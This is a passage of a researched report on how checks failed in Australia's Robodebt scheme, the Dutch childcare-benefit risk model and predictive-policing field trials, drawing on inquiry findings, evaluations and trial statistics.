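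Britton's account of his own resistance needs some caution because he had helped to design the scheme and was recalling events from nine years earlier. The Canberra Times reported that in his earlier evidence to the Royal Commission, he said that failing to deliver "wasn't really an option" and that staff had "pushed on". The two accounts could both be true if he delayed the launch but did not expect to prevent it. The Royal Commission also concluded that the system had serious unresolved faults, so the evidence for them does not depend on his word.

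In March 2016 an officer warned by email that the system might count the same earnings twice if an employer appeared under two names, and asked whether to proceed or look for a software fix. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence of a reply. The Royal Commission later listed duplicated earnings from mismatched employer names among the faults of the live system.

Averaging was also more common than the pilot had suggested. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of everyone who had been through the online system. A likely reason is that replying no longer did much to prevent averaging. Many people logged on and confirmed the employer's name and total, as the letter asked, and the system then averaged the total without warning them.

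### Complaints, staff warnings and tribunal decisions

The department had removed most of the checks it made before raising a debt, so errors would have to emerge through complaints and appeals, which it had also made difficult. Debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, and some people first heard of a debt from a debt collector.

By October 2016 the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office was receiving many complaints about Robodebt and tracking them as a single issue. Human Services did not set up its own way of identifying these complaints until November, when it added a box for staff to tick if a complaint might point to a systemic problem. In December the number of complaints about benefit debts and data matching almost tripled, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission.

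The Royal Commission found that ministerial briefings during 2016 reported record numbers of reviews but left out the staff's concerns and the faults in the system. When a benefits worker told a journalist about some of the errors in January 2017, Alan Tudge, then the responsible minister, dictated a response in less than 15 minutes. It did not address the incorrect debts. The department publicly said the worker's claims were wrong but also introduced a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were right.

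In June 2016 the Ombudsman's office asked whether Human Services could lawfully add the 10% penalty automatically when a person had not been in contact. On 30 June, before the rollout, a departmental lawyer correctly advised that it could not, because the law exempted people with a reasonable excuse. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, was still complaining to the minister about the penalty.

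The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn individual debts, was inconsistent at first. In May 2016 one member required the department to obtain payslips. A manager suggested watching closely for similar cases, but on 2 June another official told internal reviewers to keep following the existing process. Three weeks later a different tribunal member upheld an averaged debt as reasonable in the absence of better information. An official who saw only those two decisions could honestly have thought the question was still open.

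In November 2016, a recipient was challenging a debt of A$2,495 at the tribunal's second, higher level. A departmental lawyer recommended waiving the whole debt, partly because a hearing would cost far more than the amount owed and partly because it might raise the question of how the department had calculated the debt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission quotes the advice in full. By waiving the debt, the department helped that recipient and saved money, but it also avoided a ruling that could have helped other recipients.

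As more tribunal members rejected averaging, the department complied with each decision but kept averaging other recipients' income. The Royal Commission found that it should have referred such decisions to Social Services so that the departments could appeal or change the practice. The tribunal did not publish decisions made at its lower level, so a recipient's lawyer could not easily find out that another recipient had won on the same point.

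### January 2017 and the Ombudsman's investigation

By January 2017 newspapers and television were running many stories about false debts. The department's secretary (its most senior official), its chief counsel and its most senior specialist in social security law were all on leave for at least part of the crisis. Barry Jackson, the acting secretary, noticed that officials defended averaging by saying the department had always done it, and he asked what legal authority there was for it.

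Around the same time Karen Harfield, who ran the compliance division, suggested declaring a major incident, which would have allowed the department to reconsider whether the scheme's original assumptions still held. Harfield told the Royal Commission that Golightly angrily rejected the idea by telephone and said that such decisions were hers to make. Only Harfield has given this account of the call, although other officers who had worked under Golightly described her management very similarly to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. If Harfield's account is accurate, the person in charge of the system's daily operation could propose a halt but could not order one.

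The department paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, and the Ombudsman opened an investigation. The investigation was the best chance to end the scheme early, because the Ombudsman was independent, had legal powers to investigate and was asking whether averaging was lawful.

Social Services held legal advice from 2014 that averaging was probably unlawful. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, did not mention that advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January, the Royal Commission found. Her department then obtained a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averaging "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law. It gave the Ombudsman this opinion first. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the process by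 letting people correct the figures. The Royal Commission called this untrue, because the proposal had always included that opportunity.

Wilson told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that until 15 January 2017 she had believed Human Services was keeping an assurance not to use averaging. Her account covers the period before the Ombudsman's investigation, and the Commission found that she intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

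The Ombudsman chose not to question the scheme's legal basis. His April 2017 report listed many technical problems but concluded that the system raised accurate debts on the information available to it. This conclusion obscured a problem with that information, which was often an annual total. Officials at Human Services had contributed a good deal to the report, and ministers later cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful.

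The online system resumed after the report came out. The scheme continued until late 2019 under several names. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists Employment Income Confirmation and Check and Update Past Income among them. The Ombudsman raised the legal question again in 2018 and accepted the department's assurances. In 2019 Human Services persuaded him to leave the question out of a follow-up report.

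### The consultants' report that the department never received

In 2017 Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to examine the scheme's operational problems and plan improvements. PwC prepared a critical report, but the department never took delivery of it, according to the Royal Commission.

The two inquiries differ over who was responsible for PwC not providing its written report. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary, told a PwC employee in about June 2017 not to provide it. The report was substantially complete by then, and the department still paid the rest of the fee. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which has since published the Royal Commission's finding, required PwC to hand over any record of an instruction or decision not to finish the report. PwC produced eight documents, none of which mentioned such an instruction or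 decision. The NACC concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

If PwC had delivered its report, the department's files would have contained a critical document that an investigator could have found. The report might not have ended income averaging, since the department had asked PwC about how the scheme operated.

### How the scheme ended, and whom it harmed

In mid-2018 a tribunal member ruled that averaging was unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August 2018 received a draft stating that the law did not permit the method. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

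Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that an average could not establish the debt of someone with irregular earnings. Human Services recalculated the applicant's debt to nil, hoping to end the case, but also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's leading legal adviser. In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not support a debt without further evidence of steady earnings over the same period. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, nearly five years after one of its lawyers first expressed doubts in writing.

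In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. In November it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. The refunds and write-offs don't account for the time people spent proving that they owed nothing, or the distress of those who felt accused of fraud.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them. The department may have reviewed each person's case in response, but none of the deaths led either department to review how the scheme raised debts.

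The Royal Commission's overview gives no separate count of the people the scheme pursued after early 2017, when its faults were public. Even if all 99,404 people with averaged online debts in January 2017 later received refunds, more than 280,000 other people did too. Their debts came either from the earlier manual program or from the period after January 2017. A large share of the harm may therefore have come after the warnings, although these figures can't show exactly how much.

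### What the two inquiries found about individuals

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC decided in 2024 to take no action. Its inspector then found that the NACC commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer recommended an investigation. The investigation's 2026 report gives the Royal Commission's findings on each person along with its own.

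| Person and role | Royal Commission | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped write a proposal apt to mislead cabinet, knowing that it left out averaging | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
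| Catherine Halbert, senior official, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Knowingly involved in misleading cabinet, stopped a request for legal advice, and told PwC not to provide its report | No corrupt conduct |
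| Scott Morrison, minister | Took no step to ensure that the departments developed the legal change; whether he knew that the proposal was misleading was a matter for further consideration | No corrupt conduct |

The Royal Commission examined how the scheme came about and why it lasted. The anti-corruption body had the narrower task of deciding, on the balance of probabilities, whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption. Its four findings of no corrupt conduct do not alter the evidence that the debts were unlawful or that the checks failed to stop them. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

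### Whether this was a lapse after a pilot

One of the four outcomes set out earlier, a check that ended with the pilot, explains only a small part of Robodebt. Officers handled cases by hand in 2015 and the online system later took over most of that work, so there is evidence that the check existed and that it ended. If the department had kept those officers, they might have caught duplicated earnings or a wrongly treated allowance. But they would still have averaged the income of people who did not reply, producing the same unlawful debts more slowly. The check that had protected people best was asking the employer, and the department stopped doing that when the scheme began.

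Nobody carried out a proper evaluation, so it belongs under the second outcome. A useful one would have taken little work. If the department had checked 20 randomly chosen averaged debts against payslips, and averaging was wrong as often as in the 2014 test, the chance of finding at least 15 wrong debts would have been about 2,999 in 3,000. The hundreds of monthly checks calculated earlier are for detecting small changes in a low error rate, and this error rate was very high.

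Even so, the department would have learned little from another sample that it had not known since 2014. Most of the later checks belong under the third outcome, because they produced a warning, or could have, but did not stop the scheme. The obstacle differed from check to check, so no single reform would have removed them all. For instance, publishing tribunal decisions would have made a pattern of defeats visible, but it would not have given Harfield the authority to declare a major incident.

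Some checks led to changes while the scheme was running. After the public criticism of early 2017, the department paused the online system, made improvements and added a manual check. It could still expect most of its savings after these changes. Ending averaging would have meant going back to employers for pay records in hundreds of thousands of cases, and the department did not end it until the government was about to lose in court.

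## Dutch benefits: the childcare risk model and later pilots

In April 2013 the Dutch benefits agency, Toeslagen, then part of the tax authority, began using a statistical model to choose which claims its staff should check by hand. It ran the model every month until November 2019. Officials called the first months a pilot. Five years later, staff wrote that the process had become routine and that people were slower to notice when something was wrong.

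The agency's business case, evaluations and memos do not show a careful check that ran during the pilot and then stopped, though what happened resembles such a lapse. The most important check, on claims the model rated as safe, was still only a plan at the end of 2013 and apparently never became regular.

### The scandal and the model

The childcare benefits scandal began before the risk model was introduced and extended beyond it. From roughly 2005 to 2019, the agency wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded full repayment of their benefits. It paid childcare benefit in advance and settled the amount after the year ended. The agency read the law strictly at the time, so a parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove that they had paid a €300 share of the costs might have to repay the full amount.

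The model influenced whose claims a caseworker would examine under that rule, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. It did not make the rule or decide any claim. Claimants were also investigated by other routes, including for links to intermediaries whom the authorities suspected of organising fraud. Those investigations covered 1,811 claimants in 2017, according to *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), an internal evaluation by the Belastingdienst, the tax authority. Nobody had examined whether the model would have picked out the same people.

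The model selected more than 80,000 people while it was in use. The government has since recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal, according to Dienst Toeslagen's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the agency's study of what happened to selected claims. This doesn't show that the model caused their losses, since they could also have come under suspicion in another way.

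### How the model scored a claim

The fullest description of the model is the finance ministry's data protection assessment, *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), completed more than a year after the last monthly run. Analysts began with training cases, which were past claims marked as right or wrong. If a caseworker had already checked a claim, the analysts marked it by comparing the benefit before and after the check.

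They then added indicators, which were facts about each claim and claimant such as the number of children, the rent, and the distance between home and the childcare provider. Staff had chosen the indicators in brainstorming sessions with caseworkers.

Logistic regression estimated how strongly each indicator was associated with a wrong claim. The software divided each indicator into bands and gave each band a number of points. The resulting scorecard might, for instance, give more points to a claimant with fewer than three children whose childcare was more than 25 kilometres away. A claim's risk score was the sum of its points.

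Each month, shortly before payments went out, the analysts applied the scorecard to pending new claims and changes. They began with a trial run. Staff were supposed to check a sample of the results by hand, and the analysts adjusted the model if the sample revealed a problem. After a final run with fresh data, the analysts ranked the claims and removed some, such as those where the agency had just settled an objection.

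The number of claims sent to caseworkers depended on how many they had time to handle. A "high-risk" claim was therefore one that ranked above others that month, whatever its chance of being wrong. Toeslagen acknowledged in *Evaluatie IST en Fraude* (2017), the brief for that year's evaluation, that claims with lower scores could also have a high rate of errors.

### What a caseworker did

A selected claim went to a caseworker, who checked it against the legal requirements and could ask the claimant for documents such as a rental contract. During the check, new claimants received no money, while existing recipients who had asked for a change continued to receive the old amount. The caseworker then approved the claim, changed the amount or stopped the benefit.

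The Belastingdienst's *Businesscase Intensivering Toezicht Toeslagen* (2013) allowed three months for a check, with a possible three-month extension, and stated the principle "No show, no money". The delay alone could mean that a parent with a childcare bill of €1,000 a month had to pay up to €6,000 before learning whether the claim was in order.

Caseworkers also rejected a whole claim if documents were missing, even though most corrections seemed to result from honest mistakes. In the memo *Risicoselectie Toeslagen* (Toeslagen, 2018), staff told the agency's managers that the method was rigid because it had grown out of a wish to fight fraud.

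The ministry counted this human review as a safeguard because, according to its data protection assessment, a person could spot and repair any unjustified distinction the model had drawn between claimants. But a caseworker who saw one selected file at a time could correct a wrong suspicion about one person and still, like the officers in the invented housing agency, miss a pattern across files.

### The pilot of 2013

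In its 2013 business case, the agency called the first three months, April to June, a pilot, but the claims were real and the agency withheld payments while it checked them. Each month staff used their experience to improve the model and change their working methods. The hit rate, the share of checked claims that proved wrong, rose from 30% in April to more than 85% in June.

The model and the working methods changed together, so the rise in the hit rate didn't show which of them had produced the improvement. Because of selective labels, the hit rate also didn't measure how many wrong claims the model had missed. And if a caseworker rejected a claim because the claimant had not sent a document, the hit rate would rise even if the claimant was entitled to the money.

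The business case did allow for uncertainty by assuming a hit rate of only 40% for the wider programme of anti-fraud measures, which included the model. On that basis, it forecast that the programme would cut spending by €245.6 million in 2014 and by €122.8 million a year from 2016. As with Robodebt, the savings were in the plans while the method was still new. The forecast was that risk profiles would flag 40,000 to 200,000 claims a year, but the model selected about 93,000 in total over nearly seven years.

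The development team also did some technical testing but documented little of it. In 2023, a manager from Deloitte, the consultancy the agency hired in April 2013 to help develop the model, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry. In the transcript, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2023), he describes short cycles in which the team developed a version, tested it, accepted or rejected it, and put it into use. He knew of no functional design, the document that normally sets out what a system must do. He agreed that the team had left much of its progress unrecorded and said this should have been done differently.

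He also recalled that an outside firm interviewed him for a privacy assessment and that the agency consulted the data protection authority of the time. He never saw the finished assessment. The agency arranged at least one outside review of the model in its early years, but it isn't clear from his testimony what the reviewers found or whether anyone acted on it.

### The checks that were planned

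In December 2013 managers discussed a memo on the tasks of new teams that would handle the riskiest claims. The model sorted claims into red, yellow and green. According to the memo, developing the model required checking the red claims and samples of the yellow and green ones. Random samples of green claims would have let the agency estimate how many errors the model missed.

By 2017 the samples were no longer on those teams' list of tasks. The 2017 evaluation explains that other teams had taken over some of the original tasks, but doesn't record whether anyone ever drew the samples. The December memo was also meant to be revised based on periodic evaluations, but the evaluators found that none had taken place.

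One project, Green Lane, did examine low-risk claims. In several pilots, caseworkers reviewed a large number of files to decide which claims the agency could safely pay without further checks. The Ministerie van Financiën dates the project to 2016 and notes that it later stopped. Green Lane comes closest in the Dutch record to a check that ended with a pilot, but it was a separate project, three years after the risk model's own pilot. Only claims that passed the review were added to the model's training set, as examples of correct claims, so errors that caseworkers found in supposedly safe files were not used to train it.

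Staff checked other samples more regularly. In 2017, they examined 100 claims from a high-risk batch before passing it on. These samples could reveal false alarms, but not errors among the claims the model had not flagged. By the time of the data protection assessment, staff rarely checked samples because they lacked capacity.

The 2017 evaluation looked mainly at how the teams worked. Its brief excluded the question of whether the model selected the right claims, because one of the agency's own departments was already looking into it and the government's audit service examined the technical side of the model that October. The evaluators still concluded that risk selection was of great added value, citing its high and stable hit rate, but they had no information on the claims the model had not selected.

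### How the model lost its edge

The memo of September 2018 is the best evidence that attention declined. In the early years, staff ran the model at weekends, partly to leave time in case a selection failed. As the model became more stable, they moved the run to the last working day before payments. According to the memo, what had once been a special occasion was now a standard process, in which people made choices less consciously and noticed deviations less quickly, while disruptions still occurred fairly often. The insiders who made this judgement gave no count of missed problems, but they had little reason to exaggerate their colleagues' inattention.

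Managers had asked for the memo because several figures were falling, including the number of claims handled and the money recovered. The share of claims with a risk score above 0.8 had also been falling since 2014, mostly because the model had changed. When analysts applied an older version of the model to the current claims, it found more risky claims than the newer version did. The agency had often presented the decline as a success, saying that tighter controls had made fraud harder.

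The cause was how the agency trained the model. Caseworkers checked the claims with the highest scores, and the agency used the results as new training examples. These claims resembled one another whether they turned out to be correct or incorrect, so over time the correct examples came to look like the incorrect ones.

One indicator was how far back a claim was dated. Suppose that at first 60% of the wrong examples were backdated and 10% of the correct ones. In a typical scorecard, the weight of an answer depends on the logarithm of the ratio between these shares, here ln(60/10), or about 1.8. Caseworkers then check mainly backdated claims, and many prove correct, which adds backdated claims to the correct examples. Once half of the correct examples are backdated, the weight falls to ln(60/50), or about 0.2. Backdating then hardly affects the score, even if backdated claims are as likely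 to be wrong as before.

The training set was also weak. At the start, the agency did not have enough claims it knew were correct, so it used claims from people who had reported no changes for a long time and marked them all as correct without checking them. According to the ministry's assessment, the cases collected in 2013 were of uneven quality and their origin was not always recorded.

The memo recommended checking 300 rent claims and 150 childcare claims that the model had not classified as risky, alongside the 1,500 riskiest. It also proposed regular meetings, monthly reports and a broad evaluation twice a year. At the time, a high-risk rent claim took about three and a half hours to handle and a childcare claim about seven. If low-risk claims had taken as long, the 450 extra checks would have needed some 2,100 hours, or about 15 full-time caseworkers for a month. The specialist teams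 had the equivalent of 80 full-time staff in 2017 and already couldn't keep up. Low-risk claims would probably have been quicker, but the estimate helps to explain why production targets kept taking priority over such checks.

### Discrimination in who was selected

In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That month, the tax authority's managers permanently shut the model down because it did not comply with European data protection law. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority, partly for the model's use of nationality.

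According to the ministry's 2021 assessment, tests had shown that whether a claimant was Dutch had no effect on the risk score, and analysts had stopped using the nationality indicator some years earlier. Even if that is right, it doesn't answer the authority's objection to processing the information at all. In March 2021, the data were still in the files that fed the model.

A second problem came to light in April 2022, when the ministry analysed which people caseworkers had reviewed between 2014 and 2019. It sent the results to parliament with the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022). The analysis showed that an indicator based on the age of a person's citizen service number had a discriminatory effect. Someone who moves to the Netherlands as an adult will usually have a newer number than someone of the same age who was born there, so the indicator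 could partly stand in for origin. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

The agency could have done an analysis like this before 2022. It required a count of who was selected, which the agency could have made every year. But the agency routinely tracked the number of claims, the hit rate and the money recovered. The reports that staff proposed in 2018 would have included mostly the same figures, plus some quality measures that staff had yet to define.

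The parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy went further in its February 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"). It concluded that the model had no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also criticised the agency for confusing the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The agency had built the model to find claims with a high chance of error, but then treated the claimants as possible fraudsters.

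Officials also used the risk scores outside the monthly selection. The ministry hired PwC in October 2022 to find out how widely, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023). PwC found that using the scores in joint work with other bodies had not directly led to benefit cuts. The inquiry still listed the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores among the model's failings.

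### Why nobody could reconstruct the selection

After the discrimination became known, the government concluded that it could not reconstruct whether a particular person would have been selected without the unlawful indicators. The records suggest several reasons.

The model's weights and cut-offs changed as analysts added new examples, so the same claim could score high in one month and lower in another. Removing one indicator would also have changed the weights of the rest. To recalculate a score, an investigator would need that month's training cases, scorecard and source data. Staff had not always recorded where training cases came from, and they had kept most working documents outside the central archives. When the ministry published papers about the model in 2021, it could not guarantee that they were complete.

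Whether an indicator caused someone's selection also depends on how many files caseworkers could handle. Suppose they had time for 1,000 claims a month and an unlawful indicator moved someone from 1,050th place to 950th. That person was selected because of the indicator, but an investigator would have to rescore everyone near the cut-off to prove it. This would have been a routine calculation if the agency had saved each month's scorecard and ranked list, along with the data behind them.

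### Parliament and the courts

Parliament knew about the model from 2013, when the government presented it as one of several measures against organised benefit fraud after a fraud ring was discovered that year. This reassured politicians who wanted fraud stopped and gave them no particular reason to ask who was being selected. The ministry explained in detail how the model worked only in late 2021, at parliament's request and two years after the last run.

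The courts reviewed individual decisions. A judge could rule on whether a claimant was entitled to a benefit, but the model had already selected the claim before there was any decision to appeal. Even a successful appeal would not have exposed a pattern in the selection. The 93,000 selected claims led to 3,700 objections to the agency and only 334 appeals to the courts, about one appeal for every 280 claims.

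Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted the agency's strict reading of the childcare rules. Parents who appealed could therefore lose even when the agency's demand was out of all proportion to their mistake, and the agency could take each win as confirmation that it was applying the law correctly.

Objections might have been a better warning, because they were more numerous and went to the agency itself. But the 2017 evaluation found that the teams handling objections, complaints and telephone calls had almost no connection with those who planned the checks, and no structured way to pass on what they heard. The agency could therefore correct one person's claim and keep making the same mistake with others.

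### The 2024 file study

By 2024 several investigations had examined the model, but there was little evidence on what happened to people after it selected them. The agency first analysed its data and found that 60% to 70% of the selected claims had been reduced or stopped. About 67,000 of these claims were for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. The agency then asked whether caseworkers had treated people harshly because the model had selected them.

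Caseworkers who had never handled the model's cases reviewed 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half from other checks. For childcare, the comparison files were claims that staff had considered risky because the amounts were high. For rent, they were files of people whom a caseworker had previously marked for manual checks. The reviewers recorded each step without judging whether it was justified.

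| What the reviewers counted | Childcare: model | Childcare: comparison | Rent: model | Rent: comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for evidence | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 | 423 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 | 197 of 499 | 186 of 423 | 7 of 12 |
| Reminder sent after that | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 | 44 of 186 | 4 of 7 |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 | 44 of 600 | 6 of 600 |
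| Marked for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 | 214 of 600 | 90 of 600 |
| Entered in a register of fraud signals within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 | 11 of 600 | 10 of 600 |

Dienst Toeslagen concluded that there was no sign of harsher handling after selection by the model. The childcare figures support this on several points. Caseworkers sent more reminders to people the model had selected and telephoned slightly more often. The government had recognised 146 of 500 claimants in the model group and 145 of 500 in the comparison group as victims of the scandal, excluding files that the reviewers had picked because the claimant was a recognised victim. The similar numbers suggest that the harm came from how the agency handled suspicious claims in general.

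The rent comparison is of little use, as the agency acknowledged. People in the rent comparison group had usually been checked shortly before, so caseworkers still had their documents and asked for new ones in only 12 of 600 files. Across both benefits, the study reports 140 telephone contacts in the model group against 83 in the comparison group as a result in the model's favour, but two-thirds of that difference comes from the rent comparison.

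The largest difference went the other way. Caseworkers marked 39% of the childcare claimants selected by the model for future manual checks, compared with 31% of the others. If both groups were simple random samples, chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 200 studies. Among childcare claims that ended in a stop, caseworkers marked 91 of 100 in the model's group and 51 of 100 in the other. Every later claim or change from a marked claimant went to a caseworker. The agency played this down because caseworkers rarely asked for new evidence afterwards, but the manual checks were still a consequence that fell more heavily on people the model had selected.

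The sample also cannot show whether selection by the model made a claim more likely to be stopped, because the reviewers took equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as 100 stopped claims and 100 unchanged ones, from both the model-selected group and the comparison group. They could still compare the steps that led to a stop. They did not decide whether the model had been right to select someone or whether a caseworker's decision was lawful.

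The agency could label a person as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and that person could then lose the right to a personal repayment plan. It gave this label to 3,085 (12%) of the 26,054 childcare claims that the model selected, compared with fewer than 1% of the rent claims. There were no such figures for the comparison groups, so the study cannot show whether selection by the model made the label more likely.

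According to the files, of the 100 claimants whose childcare benefit was stopped after the model selected them, 92 had received a letter asking for evidence, and 88 of those had sent no reply or an incomplete one. The law required the agency to send a reminder before stopping a benefit for this reason, but caseworkers had sent one in 6 of the 88 cases. Thirty of the 100 claimants objected or asked for a review, and 21 of them succeeded. The sample is small, but it shows that a "hit" could be someone who had failed to answer a letter and was later found to have a valid case.

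Two professors, the psychologist Rick van Baaren and the statistician Peter van der Heijden, supervised the study. They endorsed the report but warned that caseworkers might have been needlessly harsh in every group, which a comparison between groups would not detect. They advised the agency to define harshness and set up a system to monitor it. The professors had also chaired the working group's meetings and helped design the research, so they were not independent reviewers.

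The government has not yet decided, based on the study and the earlier investigations, whether to compensate people the model selected. The agency said in the study it was following the discussion of similar payments at the tax authority and at DUO, the student-finance agency.

### Later pilots

The agency still wants software to help it choose which claims to examine, because it cannot check them all by hand. In December 2024 it was running the second pilot of IGB-huur, a new model for rent benefit. The pilot was meant to test how well the model worked and to supply data for two assessments, one of the model's effects on human rights and one of data protection. The agency also expected to learn what it had to change before it could use the model regularly, and promised to tell parliament when it would start doing so and why.

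This is a more cautious start than in 2013, when the model went straight into monthly use on live claims. The agency could still decide not to go ahead. Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate, after evaluating the results of a pilot.

If the rent model goes into regular use, the agency will again have to decide whether to spend caseworkers' time on claims that the software rates as low-risk. The December 2013 plans included such checks but did not fix the number of claims or protect the hours needed to examine them, and the specialist teams spent their time on the claims with the highest scores.

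## Predictive policing: field trials and later audits

Like the Dutch benefits agency, police forces cannot check everything, so some use software to decide where officers should look first. Unlike Robodebt and the Dutch risk model, several crime forecasts were tested in randomised field trials, which found small, uncertain or no effects. Police in Chicago and Los Angeles then used their systems for years without a test that could have settled whether they worked.

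### Forecasts about places and scores for people

A place forecast ranks small squares on a map by the chance of a crime there. PredPol, a commercial program that Los Angeles began using in 2011, borrows its method from the study of earthquakes. A burglary, like an earthquake, makes another one nearby more likely for a while. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, give the expected rate of crime in a square at time t as:

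λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's usual daily rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds a risk that starts at θω and then fades. Suppose a square normally has one burglary every 100 days, so μ is 0.01, and that θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Straight after a burglary, the daily rate triples to 0.03. A week later it is about 0.02, and after a month it is almost back to normal. In the trial, each square was 150 metres across, and the software marked the 20 highest-ranked squares in each police division. Officers received the map at roll call and went to the marked squares when they were not busy with other work.

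Other systems score people, as Los Angeles did in LASER, a programme against gun crime that also had a place-based part. The *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes the original rules. A person received five points each for gang membership, for being on parole or probation, for any arrest with a handgun and for any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. Analysts in each police area listed the 12 people with the most points as "Chronic Offenders", and the area's commander assigned officers to follow up with letters, home visits or probation checks.

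A wrong place forecast wastes a patrol and may expose whoever is on that street to an unnecessary stop, while a wrong score can keep affecting the person who was scored. The police activity that either kind of system causes can also reinforce its predictions, as in the example of Northtown and Southtown.

### The Shreveport experiment

In 2012 the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran the first randomised trial of predictive policing to reach publication. A federal grant paid for the trial, and the department's analysts built the forecasting model. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014).

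The department randomly split four high-crime districts into two equal groups and did the same with two medium-crime districts, so three districts used forecasts and three did not. For each 400-by-400-foot square, analysts estimated the chance of at least one property crime in the next month, and coloured the square orange if the chance was 40% to 60% and red if it was higher. Commanders sent officers on paid overtime to the coloured squares. The comparison districts also paid for overtime patrols, but sent them to places where crimes had already clustered. The trial therefore compared forecasts with ordinary crime maps, which is a harder test than comparing them with nothing.

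Officers' tactics in the marked squares varied. In two districts under one commander, they worked in pairs, ignored routine calls, stopped people for minor violations and asked about recent burglaries. In the third, officers drove alone, also answered calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Commanders were supposed to agree on a common approach at monthly meetings, but the meetings never took place.

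Property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district where police used forecasts and by about 24 where they did not, compared with the same seven months of 2011. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54, so the result is compatible with anything from about 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more. Forecast districts had about 357 crimes each in the earlier period. RAND calculated that a trial this small could reliably detect only a fall of about 30% or more.

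Overtime in the forecast districts also fell, from about 1,200 hours a month between June and August to about 400 a month between September and December. Staff blamed holidays, illness, injuries, a shortage of good vehicles and more attractive overtime elsewhere. Nobody told RAND that they had cut the hours because the programme was working. The decline happened while outside evaluators were still studying the project, so the end of a pilot cannot explain it.

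In the first four months, crime in the two districts with the more intensive patrols fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts. This is the best evidence for the programme, but RAND warned against relying on it. The evaluators had run 18 such tests, and similar gaps had appeared between the two groups in earlier years, when there was no programme. Crime in the two districts also stayed down in September after overtime fell by more than half, although a delayed effect could explain that.

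Officers valued the patrols more than the forecasts. Some said residents had begun waving at patrol cars and offering more information. But the squares marked on the maps changed little from month to month, and officers looking at a new map said they already knew where the hot spots were.

### The PredPol trial and an independent one

The published trial of PredPol reported a clearer success. Five of its seven authors, including the company's two co-founders, held stock in the company, and the other two worked for the police forces taking part. The design protected against some of the bias these interests might introduce. Each day in three Los Angeles divisions, the software and a human crime analyst separately chose their squares, and a random draw decided which map officers would use. The maps looked alike, and neither officers nor their commanders knew which method had produced the map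 they were given. The trial covered 510 days of patrols across the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

The software forecast crime better than the analyst did. In one division, Mohler and colleagues compared the software's squares with the analyst's on days when officers were using neither set. The software's squares contained 4.7% of the crimes, more than double the analyst's 2.1%, but over 95% of crimes still happened elsewhere.

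It is much less certain whether the software reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues related the number of crimes each day to the minutes officers spent in the marked squares. They estimated that patrols using the software's map cut crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division, compared with no patrols in those squares. The estimate for the analyst's map was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

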